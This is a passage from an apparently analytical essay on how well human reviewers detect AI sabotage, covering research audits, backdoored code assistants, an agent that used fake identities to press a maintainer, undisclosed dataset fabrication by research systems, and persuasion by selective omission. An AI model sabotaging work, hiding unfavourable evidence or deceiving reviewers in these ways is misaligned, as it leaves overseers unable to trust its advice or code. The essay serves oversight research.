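Each of the three leading models fully identified at least one flaw that no human had noticed, while people fully identified one flaw that every model missed completely. No person or model fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws, and five of those 13 were major. A laboratory that replaced its human auditors with models would still have to work out whether it could trust the models.

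Gan, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built *Auditing Sabotage Bench*, a benchmark for detecting and fixing sabotage in existing machine-learning codebases. It is easier to repeat with each new model than a contest that takes an expert weeks. Shenoy and colleagues see two drawbacks in it. The code comes from published research, so an AI auditor may already know the correct result. The saboteur may also be limited to small changes in a project whose overall plan is fixed, whereas an adviser who helps choose the plan is not.

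They also describe *ResearchArena* (2026), in which Libon and colleagues had AI agents sabotage model training and other engineering work. Monitors that could run and probe the agents' work caught more of the sabotage than monitors that could not, but they still missed some. This suggests the AI auditors in the table could improve if they were allowed to run experiments.

### How honest mistakes hide deliberate ones

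The auditors struggled partly because honest research also has flaws. The organisers did not require the honest projects to be perfect, since they wanted to compare sabotage with what a competent person produces in limited time. The record of an honest project could include bugs, abandoned attempts and debatable choices of method, any of which an auditor might suspect was deliberate.

Research by AI agents currently contains many such problems. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) checked papers written by three coding agents against the underlying code and results. The share of papers whose experiments were too small to support their conclusions ranged from 26% for Claude Code to 82% for Kimi Code.

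Suppose that half of all projects are sabotaged, as in the audits, and that every sabotaged project contains an underpowered experiment. If 26% of honest projects also contain one, an auditor who finds one should raise her probability of sabotage from 50% to about 79%. If 82% of honest projects contain one, she should raise it only to 55%. The flaw is equally damaging in both cases, but in the second it is almost useless as evidence of motive.

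Automated systems can also produce flaws that look like cheating although nobody has shown any intent to deceive. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two open-source AI research systems a made-up classification task. The systems sometimes used only part of the data provided, or invented their own dataset, without saying so in the paper. In one case, the system's logged reason was that a synthetic dataset would make prototyping faster. The researchers attributed this behaviour to a preference for quick ways to get good results. The omission would look the same to an auditor if a saboteur had made it.

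Reviewers treat some kinds of flaw as more suspicious than others. In *FARS* (2026), people checked papers written by an automated research system against the system's code, logs and raw outputs, and decided which problems were breaches of research integrity. They flagged fabricated results as breaches in 16 of 21 mentions and invented methods or baselines in 20 of 22, but problems of language and reasoning in only 4 of 31. They recorded many concerns about experimental design, the most common kind of problem, as ordinary weaknesses. This is fair to honest authors, whose weak designs usually come from inexperience or a small budget, but it makes reviewers slow to suspect the kind of flaw that a sabotaging adviser has the most opportunity to introduce.

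The same thing happened in one of the sabotaged projects in the Redwood study. One of its three human auditors correctly identified the major flaw, a poor choice of method, but still put the probability of sabotage below 50%. This was reasonable, since honest researchers often choose poor methods. Identifying the flaw was enough to repair the experiment, but it would not have led anyone to investigate the researcher.

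### What a saboteur has to know in advance

A saboteur can change an experiment's conclusion more easily if they know what it would otherwise be. Making a technique look bad, for example, achieves nothing if it was going to fail anyway. Shenoy and colleagues therefore tested how well people can predict research results. Before six of the honest experiments, three or four researchers, including the one who would later do the sabotage, predicted the answers to the main questions. On average, 40% of their answers were fully correct, 28% were partly correct and 33% were wrong. Ten AI models were fully correct between 34% and 47% of the time.

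The saboteur had also planned its flaws before running eight of the honest experiments, and often changed the plans afterwards. Its favourite planned flaw appeared in only five of the ten sabotaged records that followed, and seven records contained major flaws it thought of after seeing the honest result. The study did not test the discarded plans, so some might have worked. But the honest results clearly influenced what the saboteur did, and a model working on a new question would not have such results.

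Poor prediction can also expose a saboteur. The project on the effects of finetuning was one of the hardest to predict, with only 27% of answers fully correct. Late in the sabotaged version, the saboteur ran a comparison that was supposed to show no difference. It showed a clear improvement instead, which led first the AI auditors and then the human auditors to one of the three major flaws. No human found the other two. A real saboteur has to keep a false result consistent with every later experiment, including those that other people choose to run.

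This protection doesn't always work. A saboteur who can see the results as they come in can wait to interfere until they suggest an unwelcome conclusion. And if the aim is only to slow a project down, a model doesn't need to know how it would have ended, because doing every step a little badly will usually be enough.

The difficulty of prediction also hurts the auditor. It is natural to be suspicious of a surprising result, but surprise is only informative if the auditor's expectations are usually right. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that a sabotaged experiment always gives the wrong one, and that experts predict the right one with probability *a*. An honest result surprises them when they guessed wrong, which has probability 1 − *a*. A sabotaged result surprises them when they guessed right, which has probability *a*. If half of all experiments are sabotaged, the probability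 that a surprising result comes from sabotage is

0.5*a* / [0.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*)] = *a*

A surprising result is therefore strong evidence of sabotage if the experts are right 95% of the time, but almost no evidence if they are right 55% of the time. Many questions in the Redwood study called for rankings or quantities, so its 40% cannot be put directly into this formula. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) offers a rough guide for yes-or-no questions. People in that study predicted whether particular advances in AI research would happen, and were right 73% of the time. At that rate, 27% of surprising results would be honest, and 27% of the results that matched expectations would be sabotaged.

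Experts also disagree about what is surprising. Four people predicted the results of one of the six experiments, and their scores ranged from 32% to 81%, with half credit for partly correct answers. A reviewer who distrusts a result because it surprised her may be worse at predicting results than other experts.

### How far the results reach

One person created all twelve sabotaged records, two of which are nearly identical. The intervals allow for different projects and auditors but not for a different saboteur, who might be much easier or much harder to catch. The study gives stronger evidence that research sabotage can get past careful reviewers than it does about how often this would happen.

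Some features of the study made the saboteur's task easier than it might be in practice. The saboteur knew the honest result and had no limit on thinking time, while the auditors had 90 minutes to examine work that took days or weeks. The auditors also varied in experience, and not all of them were experts in the field. Shenoy and colleagues think people with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better. Among the fifteen auditors who described their background, those with more experience did not clearly do better, but some of the experience groups contained only one or two people.

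Other parts of the setup also helped the auditors. They knew that about half the records were sabotaged, whereas a laboratory would expect far fewer, and false alarms matter much more when sabotage is rare. After each audit, they learned whether the record had been sabotaged, which a laboratory often could not tell them. The saboteur also had to attack a question even when it had no convincing way to do so, while a misaligned model could do honest work and wait for a better opportunity.

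To estimate what such patience might achieve, the researchers used the saboteur's own ratings, made before the audits, of how easy each attack would be to detect. No human or AI auditor even partly identified any flaw in the two attacks that the saboteur rated hardest to detect. Yet the human auditors were no less suspicious of those projects than of the others. Two attacks are too few to generalize from, but the results suggest that an auditor may sense that something is wrong with a project without being able to say what.

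### From finished projects to bare advice

The auditors reviewed complete projects, while the researcher with three experiments has only a recommendation and some reasons. She is worse off in one respect, because she has no code or logs to examine. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four methodological faults in AI-generated research. Its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures from Luo and colleagues of 53.7% and 81.5%.

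In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists evaluated AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Several also praised the models for finding discrepancies by going through the code, and one thought this was the only way the models had done better than the human reviewers. An AI reviewer that is given only a suggestion has no code to go through, and Anthropic expects its own monitoring to work less well on such suggestions.

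A researcher who asks for advice during a working day is also unlikely to be looking for sabotage, because she wants to get on with her experiment. The auditors, by contrast, started each record with even odds that somebody was trying to deceive them, and had 90 minutes with no other work to do.

But she has some advantages that the auditors lacked. If she writes the code and the report herself, an adviser who only recommends experiments can plant flaws only in the design and the choice of question, and she can see both before she spends any money. She can decline a weak design without deciding whether the weakness is deliberate. Over the following weeks she will also learn far more about the project than an auditor can in 90 minutes. A comparison that the saboteur made by mistake exposed a major flaw in the finetuning project, and a researcher who runs her own experiments can deliberately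 make many comparisons that the adviser did not plan for.

The adviser also has to give its recommendation before anyone knows the result. To lead her to a particular false conclusion, it would have to predict what a badly designed experiment will show. The predictions in the Redwood study suggest that current models would often get this wrong.

An AI needs to know much less to steer a researcher towards the weaker of two ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads two research ideas and predicts which will score better on a set of benchmarks, without running either. It was right 77% of the time. A system with that ability could deliberately recommend the worse idea just as reliably. A researcher who followed its advice would then pick the better idea 23% of the time, compared with 77% if the advice were honest and 50% if she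 chose at random.

None of the recommendations would need to contain an error that a reviewer could point to, since each recommended idea might be respectable but less good than the alternative. The researcher could detect the pattern by occasionally running both ideas and counting how often the recommended one turned out better. Ten comparisons would usually be enough to tell an adviser that is right 77% of the time from one that is wrong 77% of the time, provided the adviser did not know which choices she would check.

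## Do programmers notice when an assistant's code has been weakened?

Once the researcher has chosen an experiment, she may ask the model to write the code for it. She can run and test the code, unlike the recommendation. But a successful run mostly shows that the program does what she asked, and seldom rules out that it also does something else.

Suppose a university wants a web page that lists students by subject, and a model writes the program. If the program has a functional bug, it might list chemists under physics, and a test or a student will soon reveal it. If it has a security weakness, it might put whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. Visitors who type "physics" get the right list, so the program passes ordinary tests, but a visitor who types part of a command may be able to read other people's records. The university finds out when somebody attacks the page,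 or when somebody who knows about such attacks reads that line of code.

A poor design choice can take longer to notice. The program might load every student record each time someone opens the page, which is fine for 200 students but not for 200,000. When the page slows down, a programmer will probably assume the code was written in a hurry. The researcher's own code might similarly use a poor method for handling missing measurements. The program runs without errors, and she has no correct result to compare its output with.

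### A deliberately weakened assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professional developers would notice insecure suggestions. The researchers retrained an open model called CodeGen so that certain ordinary words in a request made it suggest insecure code. They recruited 30 developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten developers used an assistant that wrote code from a description, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no assistant. All 30 had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up the internet address of a website.

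The table shows how many wrote vulnerable code. The figures in brackets are the share who did so by accepting the planted suggestion.

| Weakness | Assistant that writes code | Assistant that completes code | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database open to a visitor's commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
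| Computer open to a visitor's commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

All but one of the programs passed the researchers' functional tests, and a developer with no assistant wrote the one that failed. Most developers with the code-writing assistant skimmed its suggestions and mainly checked that the output was what they expected. Security expertise did not help much. None of the eight security experts with an assistant used a secure encryption key, while two of the twelve other developers did. Most of the experts already knew about this kind of weakness but said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available.

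The developers without an assistant did better on encryption and the address lookup, but apparently not because they were more alert. Four of them found the same web page with a secure encryption example. Eight wrote a safe address lookup because Python's default setting is safe, and they never considered changing it. On the database task, which had no such default, nine out of ten wrote vulnerable code. Good examples and safe defaults seem to have protected these developers more than their own judgement did, and a sabotaging assistant can replace both the examples and the defaults.

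The study had no group that used an honest assistant, so it cannot separate the effect of the planted weaknesses from the effect of relying on an assistant at all. The tasks were also unrelated to the developers' real work, where they might have taken more care.

### When nobody has tampered with the assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied an assistant that nobody had deliberately weakened. They gave 33 participants access to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 others worked without it. Most participants were students. Those with the assistant wrote secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. On the encryption task, 21% of them wrote a secure solution, compared with 43% of those without it. For adding a record to a database, the figures were 36% and 50%.

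The participants with the assistant nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Those who trusted the assistant least tended to write the most secure code. One participant asked for a function to sign messages, wrote tests that checked only whether it worked, saw them pass and submitted an insecure answer.

When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and the number of comparisons, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on any single task. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) also cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which an assistant led to only 10% more security bugs in C, where Perry and colleagues' own results were mixed. The evidence that an ordinary assistant makes people's code less secure is therefore weaker than the evidence that people accept insecure code when an assistant suggests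 it.

Codex and CodeGen are long out of date, but later models also write insecure code without anyone tampering with them. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a set of tasks in which models wrote server code for websites. About half of the working programs were still open to attack. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better.

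Security flaws are common in honest code, so finding one is weak evidence of sabotage, as is finding an underpowered experiment in AI-written research. Suppose 1% of programs are sabotaged, all of those contain a security flaw, and 45% of honest programs do too. A reviewer who finds a flaw should then raise her probability of sabotage from 1% to only about 2%.

### What people miss when the tests pass

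Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent, a more modern kind of assistant that edits the program directly. Each person did six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the supplied tests in two, and in the other two contained a defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functionality.

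Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower reading would have caught more defects.

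Feedback may have helped participants notice silent defects. The share they fixed rose from 28% to 51% after the researchers showed them how their programs had done on the first three tasks. The effect of seeing a test fail seemed to fade faster. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, a reviewer who has just accepted many sound suggestions will be badly prepared for a flawed one, and most of a saboteur's suggestions could be sound.

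The silent defects in this study broke a stated requirement or failed on an unusual input, so one well-chosen test would have exposed each one. A security weakness in a program that meets all its stated requirements should be harder to find. A model trained on human approval may also learn to write faulty programs that look more convincing than the researchers' examples.

Telling reviewers that code came from an AI changes their behaviour less than they think. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, as much as 60% longer for one complex passage. Many thought they had read these passages more thoroughly, but their eyes moved in jumps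 of about the same length, which the researchers took as a sign that they had not. The study did not measure how many faults reviewers found, so the extra time may still have been useful.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which developers worked with AI assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the program would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether it had further security concerns, and it raised some that the participant had not thought of. Asking is sensible when the assistant is honest, but it would not protect against a saboteur, because the answer comes from the same source as the code.

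### Three times as much code to review

When a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, a colleague usually reviews it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

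Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Suppose the company used to handle 100 pull requests in a given period and now handles 310. The number with a human comment has risen from 39 to about 65, while the number that nobody reviewed has risen from 11 to about 99. A reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment, so the share with comments probably understates how much people read.

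He and colleagues found evidence that the added code did not cause a sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures are even less informative about sabotage, because developers reverse a change when they notice something wrong with it.

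The company's reviewers were not especially careless with AI-written code. Among pull requests from the same period, AI-authored ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, and their reviews took about 20% longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The main problem at this company was that reviewers had too much code to read, whether AI or people had written it.

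Code review is under similar strain in public AI research and development projects, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference.

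A survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties that AI-written code creates. This could be partly because the teams with the most code to review are the ones that turn to AI reviewers.

### A maintainer who refused

Human review has also stopped an AI agent that was trying to deceive the reviewer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which had internet access and some of their safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following month, describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project to complete the challenge. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Without being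 told to deceive anyone, the agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

The malicious code needed the maintainer's approval to enter the project and didn't get it. Human mediation worked as it is supposed to, and the case shows that a person can resist a capable model that lies and applies pressure. But the maintainer was in a better position than a developer using an assistant, because the proposal came from strangers whose insistence was a reason for suspicion. A developer has asked for the code, wants it to work, and has probably received good code from the same assistant many times.

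One refusal is also very weak evidence of how often maintainers refuse. If they accepted half of all such proposals, a single attempt would still fail half the time. AISI reviewed all its runs and found no real-world harm from them. But nobody has a comparable record of attempts on open-source projects in general, where successful attempts might go unnoticed. AISI is also unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, and a model trying to do harm might behave differently. AISI did not find the outcome very reassuring. It thought that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

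### How far testing and security tools reach

Code is still arguably the safest kind of advice. A programmer can rerun the same tests after every change with little effort, and scanning tools can search a whole program for known dangerous patterns. Tests are good at catching common functional bugs, provided someone other than the model wrote them.

Security tools are less dependable. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested CodeQL, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities without running the program, on 90 flaws in AI-written code. The researchers had proved each flaw was real with a logic solver, and CodeQL flagged none of them. It might do much better on other kinds of flaw, but a clean scan does not mean a program is secure.

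AI reviewers can find some of what such tools miss. When the researchers showed models 89 flawed programs that the models themselves had written and asked for a security review, the models identified 70 as vulnerable. This is encouraging, since the models would often have caught their own mistakes if asked. But all 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%. A model that planted a flaw on purpose would also have a reason not to report it, so a different model would be a better reviewer.

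Reviewing tools also vary in quality. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) found that an AI reviewer often missed critical vulnerabilities, including the kind in the student web page, and commented mostly on minor matters such as style and typos. The tool may have improved since. But the company that He and colleagues studied relied on automated review for most of its code, so its safety depended heavily on how good its own tools were.

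A security scan also cannot show whether a program is a sensible way to answer a research question. If a researcher's code discards every experiment that ended early, and the treatment she is studying makes experiments end early, her results will be badly misleading. The scan would find no security flaw, and a functional test would confirm that the program discards those experiments correctly.

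## Can true statements, selected and framed, steer a decision?

A summary of evidence can mislead the researcher even if every sentence in it is true, just as her code can pass every test and still answer the wrong question. Suppose that before designing an experiment around a training technique, she asks the model to review earlier research on whether the technique works. There are ten independent and equally informative findings, five that support the technique and five that count against it. The model describes all five favourable findings but only one of the unfavourable ones.

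She can look up each of the six findings and confirm that the model described it correctly. This won't reveal the problem, because the summary doesn't mention the other four. To find them, she would have to search the literature herself, which is the job she gave the model.

### What four missing findings are worth

Suppose each favourable finding doubles the odds that the technique works, and each unfavourable one halves them. If she starts at even odds, the five favourable and five unfavourable findings cancel out and should leave her at 50%. The summary includes all five favourable findings but only one unfavourable one. If she trusts it, she ends up at 16 to 1, or about 94%.

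Each omission doubles her final odds, so hiding an unfavourable finding has the same effect as inventing a favourable one. A fact-check can catch only the invented finding.

A model could also make one finding look like several. If it cites a paper, a press release and three news stories about the same experiment, a reader who takes them for five separate findings will reach odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. The experiment justifies only 2 to 1, or 67%.

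Framing changes the impression a fact makes. If a technique reduces failed runs from 2% to 1%, an adviser can truthfully say that it halves failures or that it prevents one failure in every hundred runs. The first description makes the technique sound much more valuable. Anyone who knows the starting rate can convert one description into the other, so framing does the most harm when the adviser also leaves out that rate.

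Slight suspicion doesn't help much. Suppose that after reading the summary, the researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the model hid four unfavourable findings. Her confidence should then be 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 50%, which is about 90%. She would probably still go ahead with the technique.

### When the reader knows what the adviser wants

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a reader should believe when her adviser has aims of its own. They analysed what economists now call cheap talk, in which the adviser can send any message without direct penalty and the reader cannot check it.

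Suppose the right number of participants for the researcher's experiment is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000. The adviser knows the right number but wants her to recruit 100 more than that. If she believed any exact number the adviser gave her, the adviser would say 500 when the right number was 400, so she cannot trust the adviser's exact numbers.

She can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose the adviser says only whether the right number is below or above 300, and she recruits 150 or 650 people, the middle of each range. If the right number is 250, the adviser wants her to recruit 350, which is closer to 150 than to 650, so it has no reason to lie. If the right number is above 300, the adviser prefers 650 and again tells the truth. But if it wanted 250 extra participants instead of 100, no message would be credible. Communication becomes less informative as the two sides'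 interests diverge. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such partly informative messages are possible, but the theorem still holds.

The researcher can reason like this only if she knows roughly how many extra participants the adviser wants. People often know roughly what a human adviser wants. They know, for example, that a salesman on commission wants to sell more. She has no such knowledge of a misaligned model, whose aims even its developer may not have identified.

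Language models also don't seem to play the game as the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave models the adviser's role and found that they revealed almost everything they knew instead of retreating into vague ranges. But they exaggerated by a constant amount, which depended on how far their interests differed from the reader's. A reader would recruit too many people every time unless they knew that amount and subtracted it. When told how many ranges to use, reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages. Some models can evidently follow the theory's strategy but don't adopt it unprompted.

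### When silence is bad news

The literature summary isn't cheap talk, because the researcher can check each finding it mentions. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a similar case, in which a salesman can hide facts about his product but cannot lie about them. Milgrom acknowledged that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument.

A salesman whose facts are all good will report every one, so a buyer who notices a missing fact concludes that it is bad. A salesman with a slightly bad fact is then better off reporting it than letting her imagine a worse one. The same reasoning applies to a salesman with a slightly worse fact, and so on, until every salesman discloses everything.

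If the researcher knows that ten findings exist and that the model has read them all, she can treat the summary in the same way. She counts the four missing findings as unfavourable, which makes five on each side, and returns to even odds, so the omission does not steer her decision.

This protection requires the researcher to know what the model could have told her. Milgrom stated explicitly that his buyer can effectively verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but the researcher usually can't. If the model searched for papers, she could use a log of the documents it opened to count the ones missing from the summary, but she has no such list of what it learned in training.

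Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, showed that an adviser who might have nothing more to report can partly conceal bad news by staying silent, and that how well this works depends on how likely readers think it is that the adviser has news. Suppose the researcher starts at even odds, and there is a 50% chance that the model knows of one further finding, which it will mention only if it is favourable. If she were certain that the model had a finding, she would infer from its silence that the finding was unfavourable, and her estimate would fall to 33%. Since she isn't certain, it should fall only to 44%, which benefits a model that is withholding an unfavourable finding.

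Silence can also be innocent. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, cite evidence from Bederson and colleagues that the highest-rated restaurants did not display their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones displayed theirs to stand out from worse restaurants. A diner who always took silence as bad news would have avoided some of the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings.

Even a reader who knows how much evidence exists may not have time to read it all. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If the researcher has time for only five of the ten findings, the model can show her five favourable ones. A trusting reader would then be 97% confident in the conclusion they support.

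A wary reader knows that the model chose the best five, so she learns only that at least five of the ten findings are favourable. The chance of that is 92% if the technique works and 21% if it doesn't, so she should give the technique about an 81% chance of working (odds of 4.3 to 1). Her reasoning is correct, but her estimate is still far above 50% because the model would have shown her a similar summary if all ten findings had been favourable. A minister reading a one-page brief is in the same position.

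### When the adviser chooses which evidence to create

An adviser can sometimes steer a decision without hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. He and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. He chooses how to investigate, the judge sees how the investigation works, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

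The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those implicated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing, but she has no better option than to convict. The investigation doesn't make her right more often. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about 30 of the people she convicts and all 40 she acquits, which is also 70 in total.

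This result is closer to the choice among three experiments than to the literature summary. The researcher runs the experiment herself, so the model cannot hide the outcome, but it can steer her by recommending a design that tends to produce a particular outcome. She may be worse off than the judge, because she can read the design without realising how often it gives false positives. If she thinks a positive result is conclusive, she will be certain when she should be only 50% confident.

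The judge can protect herself by demanding stronger evidence. If she needed to be 90% sure before convicting, the prosecutor could obtain convictions in at most about 33% of cases, nearly all of them justified. The researcher could adopt the same standard before committing her budget. But this would not have protected her from the literature summary, which made her more than 90% sure because she didn't know what it left out.

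### Changing what people think

These theories describe ideal reasoners, so experiments are needed to show how far advice moves real people. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one side. Although it only suggested text, the assistant affected both the opinions in its users' posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

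Later models are much better at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several groups of people over 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table shows how many points further each human group moved opinions than a chat unrelated to politics did, and how many more points the AI systems moved them.

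| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

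Among people who opposed their assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters, even though it let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

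Participants were also poor at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied (0.05). This suggests that an adviser who uses only true statements gives up little persuasive power and gains protection against a reader who does check.

These conversations mostly show persuasion by argument rather than omission. Participants could see which position the AI system was arguing for, whereas the researcher does not know that her literature summary is one-sided. None of the experiments compared an adviser who left out an important fact with an otherwise identical adviser who included it. They therefore show that one-sided information can influence people, but not how much of that influence comes from what the adviser left out.

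### Changing what people choose

A shift of 13 points on a scale matters to a saboteur only if it changes what somebody does. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, came closer to measuring choices. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful purchase had a low initial price, but its subscription fees eventually pushed the total over the buyer's budget.

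Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten turns with a version of GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. A neutral version tried to help them. A manipulative version had a secret instruction to steer them towards a particular harmful option. In the purchase decisions, participants who talked to the manipulative version moved to a harmful option in about 61% of cases. For the neutral version, the paper gives 28% in its results and 36% in its abstract, but the effect is large with either figure. In the emotional decisions, the shares were 42% with the manipulative version and 13% with the neutral one.

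A third version also received a list of established manipulation tactics, but this did not lead to more harmful choices. In the purchase decisions, 29% of its users mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the plain manipulative version. Most users of each version still rated it as helpful.

Sabour and colleagues also classified the tactics that the third version used. Fabricated information made up 3.9% of its responses about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. Diversion, which draws attention away from something, made up 23.1% and 14.4%. A reader looking for invented facts would have found fairly few, although the researchers did not check whether everything else was true.

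The participants had less protection than real buyers because they couldn't look up independent reviews of the products, which were imaginary and had no brand names. They also had nothing to lose by choosing badly. The model was also given each participant's personality traits from a questionnaire, which may have helped it. The experiment therefore shows how easily an adviser can change a person's choice when the person has almost no other information.

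Other experiments have measured real actions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the option of donating some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

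The AI that is best at changing people's opinions may not be the best at changing their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to talk to a model about one of eight real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign with their name and email address. But across models and strategies, the effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing. Giving people information about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Participants also did slightly more of a tedious clicking task to raise money, though this effect was no longer significant when the petition about child poverty was excluded.

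The researchers found that opinions changed most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased most among those who did. An adviser may therefore find it easier to persuade a researcher to run an experiment she already favours than to change her mind about one she dislikes. This is speculative, since signing a petition takes a minute and running an experiment takes months.

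### How long the effects last, and whether warnings help

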